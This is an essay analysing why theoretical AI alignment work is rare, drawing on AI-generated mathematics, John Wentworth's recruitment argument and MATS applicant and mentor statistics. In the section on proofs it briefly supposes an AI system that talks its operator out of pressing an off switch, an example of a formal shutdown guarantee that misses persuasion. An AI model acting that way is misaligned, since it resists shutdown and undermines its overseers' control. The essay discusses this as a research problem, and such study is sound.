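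Anthropic doesn't assume that people will keep their advantage in choosing problems. It examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next, given the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best as of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

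The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. The decisions were also small, such as what to check after a training run has crashed, and a model that makes them well may still be unable to tell which research agenda is worth two years of work. Even so, the models' judgement on such decisions improved in five months. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. If they acquire it soon, the greater demand for Connectors will have lasted only a few years.

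### Proofs in 2026

The most relevant evidence for theorists comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

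People's role in this work was already small. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described an earlier batch in which the model generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, the proof-checking program.

Some of the October results were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that also affected the other two, and the company revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but they include only those with errors that people found early. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica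 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the papers to be right or repairable and was mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof.

We also can't tell from the release how often the model succeeds. The 722 manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model failed on thousands of other problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too. A theorist who wanted help with a particular lemma would need to know how likely the model is to solve a problem nobody had selected. But even if half the results were wrong or trivial, a model that proves many new theorems in three hours each would change what an institute needs from a mathematician.

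Checking and understanding the results remains slow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians who met in London in late October complained of papers that people can hardly follow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the Lean proof probably did solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Anyone building on the paper would first have to check which of the two arguments they were relying on.

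In alignment, a correct proof can fail to establish the property the theorist cares about. Suppose she wants to show that an AI system will never stop people from switching it off. She writes this as "the system never takes an action that disables the switch", a model proves it, and Lean accepts the proof. The theorem would remain true even if the system talked its operator out of pressing the switch. Lean checks that each step follows from the previous ones, so somebody still has to notice that the definition left out persuasion.

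### Theorists or good problems?

These results affect some theoretical work more than others. A model can attempt an exact question, such as whether the estimator in AISI's debate method must take exponential time, and Lean can check the answer. AISI's request for natural assumptions that would allow a faster method is harder to delegate to a model. A model could propose a hundred sets of assumptions and prove a theorem for each, but a person who understands real debates would have to judge which are natural. Demski's question about when one intelligence can trust another is even further from a form in which a model could prove anything about it.

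AI therefore seems likely to raise the value of choosing and stating problems well, but not necessarily the value of theorists in general. A model may do much of the work of a mathematician whose main strength is finishing difficult proofs, while an experimenter who is good at spotting unreliable results could gain as much from AI as a theorist does. The forecast that employers gave MATS was about Connectors, so it doesn't imply that anyone with a doctorate in algebra will find a job.

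Timaeus prefers people who have supervised students, and Resolution is looking for philosophers, which suggests that theoretical groups are hiring accordingly. But both groups also had new funding and might have made similar hires without AI. The employers' two-year forecast runs until late 2027, and nobody has yet published a third round of interviews.

Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model is already posing some of its own questions. They told Scientific American that a few of the questions it had answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions that they consider worth answering. A surprising theorem is valuable in itself, but in alignment a surprising result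 also has to help make a real system safe.

AI could also make good theorists scarcer by taking over the work that trains them. The MATS team thought Iterators developed their judgement by running large numbers of experiments, and a mathematician learns which lemmas are worth trying partly by spending months on ones that fail. If models do this work and employers stop hiring juniors for it, fewer people will develop that judgement. An institute that saves money by not hiring a beginner in 2026 may then have trouble finding someone in 2032 who can tell whether the model's definition of "honest" is right.

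## Is the mix caused by who is available?

If alignment research is mostly experimental, one possible reason is that few people can do other kinds of work. Independent researcher John Wentworth argued in a December 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, that the field recruits people who lack the skills for its hardest problems, then rewards them for working on easier ones.

### Wentworth's argument

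Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. He assumes that most of the field works like this, refers sceptics to his earlier writing, and asks how it happened.

Part of his answer is selection. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who both get a place at MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, ARC's problem of getting a model to report honestly. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small results, and carries on. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily measure whether they help anyone survive advanced AI, so they keep paying him.

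Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people a year start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones. Suppose also that 40% of the people on hard problems stay with them each year, compared with 80% of the people on tractable ones.

| Year | On hard problems | On tractable problems | Share on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
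| 3 | 78 | 122 | 39% |
| 5 | 82 | 168 | 33% |
| Eventually | 83 | 250 | 25% |

The result is the same whether work on the easy problems is valuable or worthless. Wentworth accepts this and notes that, under his model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on.

Departures alone can hardly explain why theorists made up only 2% of McAleese's count. Even if theorists are the people working on hard problems and all of them gave up after a year, there would still be 50 theorists to 250 others, or 17% of the total. If 90% of the others stayed each year, the theorists' share would be 9%. So either far fewer people start on theory than on other work, or many who would like to do theory never get the chance.

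Wentworth thinks AI companies choose which experts to follow in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly also needs a safety strategy, and will tend to adopt the views of whichever expert allows for that speed.

Wentworth also thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged their work, because they flinch from hard ones. For example, someone working on ARC's vault puzzle realises that a thief can tamper with the camera, and wonders whether a solution could do without trustworthy cameras. She has no idea where to begin, so she returns to a version of the problem in which the cameras work. She then justifies this, perhaps by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the harder one. Wentworth sees little point in arguing with her, because she will only find another justification.

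In Wentworth's experience, physicists are the people most likely to see how to begin work on the hard problems. He puts the skill required at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree. He blames the shortage of such people on university effective altruism clubs, which he considers the main route into alignment, because they attract ordinary science and engineering students. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would therefore recruit people who have already done that study and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where colleagues would encourage work on the hard problems.

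### The replies

MATS's organisers replied that Wentworth was wrong about who attends. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows over roughly four programmes, and about half of fellows were working professionals. In the latest application round, student groups ranked sixth as a source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. This corrects Wentworth's facts but does less to weaken his point about skill, since a software developer with five years' experience doesn't necessarily have a physics postdoc's skills either.

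A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* objected that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another critic pointed to the opposite mistake of working on a problem for years without making progress. Theorists also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky. If most theorists are wrong about which problem is central, a physicist who sees how to approach the supposedly central problem may be working on the wrong one.

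Leo Gao, another researcher, thought interpretability might be in a similar position to early language models. For years many academics dismissed the idea of simply making models larger, and they disliked GPT-2, but that work led to today's systems. Wentworth largely agreed, saying that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. This is a large exception to his argument, since interpretability accounts for a fifth of the people in McAleese's count.

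An organiser of the ML4Good bootcamps doubted that physicists would help, because the field had already tried recruiting for brilliance. He had run a symposium on corrigibility for medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in Paris. In the long run, the people who did well in alignment were those with strong motivation, good judgement and a willingness to publish their thoughts, rather than the top students. He also thought Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, had achieved little for safety while at OpenAI.

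Neither example tests Wentworth's proposal very well. The students were much younger than postdocs, as the organiser partly conceded, and Aaronson is one person and not a physicist. Somebody who knew the French groups added that they had found no doctoral students for alignment but hadn't tried to. Physicists such as Paul Riechers of Simplex have since built alignment agendas, which is some evidence for Wentworth's proposal. But nobody knows how many others looked at the problem and left.

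### Ability and other qualities

Another reader doubted that the hard parts of alignment require the kind of ability physics postdocs have. She thought those parts mainly require creativity, good judgement about what makes sense, and a willingness to stay confused for years without publishable results. Albert Einstein, for example, took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it. A sceptic pointed out that such examples leave out everyone who was just as obsessed and found nothing.

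Wentworth replied that he had chosen physicists more for their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics than for their intelligence. That knowledge makes them more likely to notice that an alignment problem resembles something familiar and to borrow the tools for it. Murfet and Riechers both worked this way. Wentworth also thinks motivated people could learn most of this mathematics from textbooks.

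Mentors in theoretical alignment look for different skills. MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity" on its page for the autumn 2026 theory track. Demski's stream measures an applicant's fit roughly as philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so someone with 5 out of 10 in both would score higher (25) than someone with 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy (18). Another stream, on how groups of agents behave, requires no qualifications, only very clear and curious thinking. Simplex accepts people with significant experience in either research or software engineering.

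An unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) provides some evidence on how well selectors can spot good researchers. It compared what applicants submitted with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings.

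This is partly because mentors only rate people who were admitted. If everyone admitted has a high coding score, the remaining differences may be too small to matter. A coding test is also a poor measure of the mathematical breadth that Wentworth has in mind. But the results support the bootcamp organiser's more modest point that a selector shouldn't rely on one measure of ability.

### A separate community

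Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise the conference that Wentworth praised, was uncomfortable with the compliment. He didn't want Iliad to become one side in an "alignment culture war". He considered Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream work unfair and uninformed, and named sparse autoencoders and debate as valuable research. He also thought demonstrations of alarming behaviour in AI models probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays.

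Gietelink Oldenziel agrees that mathematical approaches are neglected and perhaps crucial. But he thinks that insulting other researchers makes it harder to win support for theory, and that theory will succeed only by engaging with quite ordinary engineering. A separate community for theorists would make it harder both to win that support and to engage with engineering.

Another theorist sympathised with Wentworth's worry. Experimental work may be valuable, the theorist argued, but so many people already do it that one more researcher would probably contribute more by working on theory. Theoretical groups may find it harder to attract people and money as experiments come to dominate. The theorist also thought the post had left out MIRI, whose retreat from agent foundations convinced many people that any similar approach was hopeless.

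A doctoral student in field theory who read the post had almost exactly the background Wentworth was asking for. The student took the risk from AI very seriously and was willing to work as an underpaid assistant to someone with bigger ideas. But the student's only lead was to apply to MATS, and the student feared ending up working on easy problems there instead of important ones.

Readers gave conflicting advice. One suggested staying away from the existing field at first, thinking about minds and AI from scratch, and talking to other physicists. That reader warned that MATS would use up the student's energy on fashionable projects and grant applications. Others thought MATS would be a good place to hear the arguments for different agendas and find colleagues who would criticise the student's ideas. The founders of Refine and PIBBSS disagreed about much the same thing.

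This student had the technical training but lacked a supervisor and a job. One case can't show how common this situation is, but it fits the experience of the organisers in Sydney, who believed that many mathematicians wanted to help but couldn't find a way into the field.

### The case for experiments

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a complaint similar to Wentworth's, but he wanted the best machine-learning researchers to join the field, whereas Wentworth wants physicists. Aschenbrenner accepted an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and thought hardly any of the 300 were working on the central problem. He wrote that many were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the others were using methods that would fail once models surpassed the people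 supervising them.

Aschenbrenner reasoned from the history of deep learning, where he thinks almost all progress has come from experiments, often with crude tricks. One of his examples is the skip connection, which adds a neural network layer's input *x* to its usual output *f*(*x*), giving *f*(*x*) + *x*.

During training, the correction for an error travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the derivative of its output. Suppose a network has 20 layers and the derivative of *f* is 0.1 in each. Without skip connections, the correction is multiplied by 0.1²⁰, so almost nothing reaches the first layer. A skip connection adds the layer's input, *x*, to its output, which adds 1 to the derivative. The correction is then multiplied by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and the first layer can learn. The algebra is simple once somebody has suggested the change, but researchers still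 had to train networks with and without it to learn how much it helped.

Aschenbrenner expected people to align deep learning systems in the same way, so he was very sceptical of MIRI's decision theory and ARC's heuristic arguments, though he respected Christiano. But he thought alignment would need more conceptual work than making AI capable had. He wanted researchers to look first for methods that might still work when people can't check a model's answers, then test them on existing models. In MATS's terms, he was asking for Connectors rather than people who never run an experiment.

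The weakness in this argument is that deep learning researchers could see when a trick failed, because the network's predictions got worse. Researchers working on ARC's vault puzzle have no such signal. Aschenbrenner knew that human supervision would fail in such cases. His approach depends on whether researchers can build tests in which they know the truth and the supervisor doesn't. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors is one such test, but its result didn't transfer cleanly to larger models.

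### What each explanation predicts

There are several ways to explain why so few people do theoretical work, and each should leave different traces:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few candidates | Few people apply to do theory, mentors turn most of them down, and places stay empty |
| Too few posts | Mentors find more suitable theorists than they have room for |
| Selection for visible output | Theorists get in, but leave or change subject sooner than experimenters |
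| Merit | People who know both kinds of work rate the experiments higher, and theory achieves little even with good funding |

The explanations can all be partly true, and one can lead to another. If funders judge that theory has little merit, they won't pay for theory posts, and students who see no posts won't train for them. But the explanations predict different outcomes when many people apply to do both kinds of work at the same time. MATS's summer 2026 programme is the best available example of this.

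### The applicants of summer 2026

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could choose more than one research track, and 1,683 chose Empirical while 687 chose Theory. The other tracks covered policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure.

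A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and the scores determined which ones reached the mentors. The mentors interviewed and tested applicants, then ranked the ones they wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top of the rankings and put the others on a waiting list.

| Stage | Theory | Share of previous stage | Empirical | Share of previous stage | Theory per 100 Empirical |
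|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | | 1,683 | | 41 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 87% | 1,592 | 95% | 38 |
| Reached the mentors | 229 | 38% | 638 | 40% | 36 |
| Ranked by a mentor | 75 | 33% | 147 | 23% | 51 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 48% | 107 | 73% | 34 |

5.2% of applicants who chose Theory received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose Empirical. If Theory applicants had succeeded at the Empirical rate, about 44 would have received offers instead of 36. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

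The analysis's figures contradict the accompanying remark that Theory and Compute Infrastructure had higher pass rates than Empirical at most stages. Theory did better only when mentors chose whom to rank, and Compute Infrastructure did worse at every step. The analysis belongs to the same unsigned set as the one on mentors' ratings, and that set isn't on MATS's website. MATS's official page, *Summer 2026*, gives the programme's size as 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which fits the 126 offers. But the page doesn't confirm the figures for each track, so small differences between tracks shouldn't carry much weight.

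The overlap between tracks matters more. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 successful Theory applicants had also chosen Empirical. Some of these applicants will have gone to work with an empirical mentor, so the number of people who came to do theory could be well below 36.

### Candidates or places?

These figures don't fit a simple shortage of candidates. Almost a third of applicants were interested in theory, and once their applications reached mentors, they were more likely to be ranked than Empirical applicants. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats a ranking as the clearest sign that selectors wanted someone, because the programme's size limits offers but not rankings. In one summer, mentors ranked 75 people who had chosen Theory, about six times the number of full-time theorists in McAleese's narrow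 count.

But MATS defines theory more broadly than McAleese does, and includes subjects such as the welfare of AI systems. A place on a three-month fellowship also requires less than a permanent job. We can't tell from these figures whether Resolution or ARC could find enough experienced researchers.

The last step in the table suggests a shortage of places. Of the 63 people on the waiting list, 39 (62%) had chosen Theory, compared with 31% of all applicants. If ranked Theory applicants had received offers as often as ranked Empirical ones, they would have received about 55 offers instead of 36.

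But mentors may differ in how many people they rank for each place. A theorist with room for two fellows might rank eight people in case the favourites go elsewhere, while an experimenter with room for two ranks three. The waiting list would then contain more theorists even if both mentors had found the same number of good candidates. At least 16 of the 39 had also chosen Empirical and may have been waiting for a place with an empirical mentor.

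The whole MATS selection process changed the balance between the tracks only a little, from 41 Theory applicants per 100 Empirical applicants to 34 Theory fellows per 100 Empirical fellows. In McAleese's narrow count, there were about two theorists for every 100 other researchers. If the MATS figures are roughly right, most of the fall in the proportion of theorists happens after selection, either during the fellowship, when people who chose Theory and another track work on the other track, or afterwards, when fellows look for jobs.

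### What the scores reward

MATS's scoring could still skew the mix in less obvious ways. In the empirical track, MATS chose by judgement to count mathematics for 7% of an applicant's score and machine-learning engineering for 17.5%. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares these weights with the ones that would best have predicted which 65 of 480 applicants the mentors ranked.

The next table applies both sets of weights to the imaginary number theorist whose application scored 5.4, and to an equally imaginary engineer who has worked directly on the mentor's subject:

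| | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' choices | Number theorist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, after any penalty | 50% | 57% | 5.4 | 5 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% | 3 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% | 10 | 4 |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% | 7 | 7 |
| **Total with MATS's weights** | | | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| **Total with fitted weights** | | | 6.3 | 5.3 |

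The engineer scores higher than the number theorist under the weights MATS used, but lower under the other weights. If the cut-off were 6, MATS would have sent the mentors the engineer, who was the wrong choice.

The fitted weights are less certain than they look. When one applicant was ranked by a mentor and another wasn't, the score MATS used is higher for the ranked applicant about 67% of the time. The fitted score is higher for the ranked applicant about 71% of the time, but this was measured on the same people whose results determined its weights, which inflates the figure. The margins of error overlap. People who are good at machine-learning engineering also tend to be good at software engineering, and a calculation based on 65 successes can't reliably separate the two. The weight of zero on machine-learning skills therefore doesn't show that mentors were indifferent to them.

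The demand for mathematics is easier to believe, because it is concentrated where one would expect it. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics predicted mentors' choices best in interpretability. Compare an average applicant with one whose mathematics score is one standard deviation higher, which would put her ahead of about five in six. With equal scores for everything else, her odds of a ranking were about 3.2 times as high in interpretability. In AI control they were about 1.2 times as high, and in tests for dangerous capabilities about 0.9 times. (The accompanying text calls the effect in control strongly negative, but the figure in the table is slightly positive.)

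So some experimenters want mathematicians too, and a scoring system that gives mathematics 7% of the score may have kept a few mathematicians away from mentors who wanted them. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never done machine learning, but on the empirical track these applicants started with a low mark on 17.5% of the score, and often with a penalty for distant experience.

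The tilt doesn't show up in the figures for Theory. In the scoring round, 38% of Theory applicants and 40% of Empirical applicants got through. But at the first screen, the language model rejected 13% of Theory applicants and 5% of Empirical ones. Theory may attract more hopeless applications, or the model may be worse at recognising good Theory applications. Someone could find out by giving a sample of the 87 rejected applications to theorists who don't know what the model decided.

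### Visible output

The summer 2026 figures can't show whether theorists leave sooner, because the fellows had only just started when the analysis was done. Testing this would require data on the later careers of people who did theory and people who did experiments, and would have to distinguish those who gave up on a problem from those who never found a job.

MATS asks its theory fellows for a paper, report or formal result by the end of a ten-week programme, although it acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments and expects many fellows to continue afterwards. A mentor who looked at the posters at a recent MATS programme found that a large majority of the projects were on fairly shallow questions. He thought that fellows' careers benefit most from having something to show, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. He had begun to choose people for his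 own stream who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without producing much.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one of MATS's organisers agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. He wanted some fellows to get one or two years of unconditional funding. If Wentworth is right that funders sometimes stop funding people who have nothing to show, such grants would let some fellows keep working on hard problems for longer.

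### Who judges merit

Nobody can yet compare the two kinds of work by results, because nobody has had to align a superhuman AI system. The nearest substitute is the opinion of experienced researchers, which MATS collects when it chooses mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors applied to MATS, and together they wanted about 223 fellows. MATS had planned for 80 places and filled 77. Twelve advisers rated the mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those rated 7 or higher, and some rated 5 to 7 to keep a variety of research.

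| Mentors' track | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

"AI agency" includes agent foundations and research on how AI systems cooperate and learn values. Its mentors were accepted at slightly below the average rate of 44%, but more often than those in interpretability, which is mostly experimental. That doesn't look like a general judgement that theory has less merit. But only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, and MATS deliberately made room for neglected subjects, so the acceptance rate may be higher than the ratings alone would have produced.

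People who applied to be MATS mentors offered to supervise nearly three times as many fellows as the programme took, so its size was limiting the number of places, at least for beginners who need a mentor for a few months. MATS doesn't report how many fellows mentors requested in each track. The number of mentors applying has since grown, reaching 115 for summer 2025.

The mix of mentors has changed as well. When a critic complained that fellows seemed to know less and less about the risks from AI, one of the organisers attributed that impression to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. He thought the shift was good. If he is right about the cause, the available mentors have shaped fellows' interests at least as much as the reverse.

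The number of Theory applicants, 687, is hard to interpret. It may leave out people who would do theory if it offered a career, since a mathematician who sees that most jobs are in empirical work has good reason to choose Empirical even if she would rather prove theorems. It also includes people who chose Theory as a second option because doing so had no downside.
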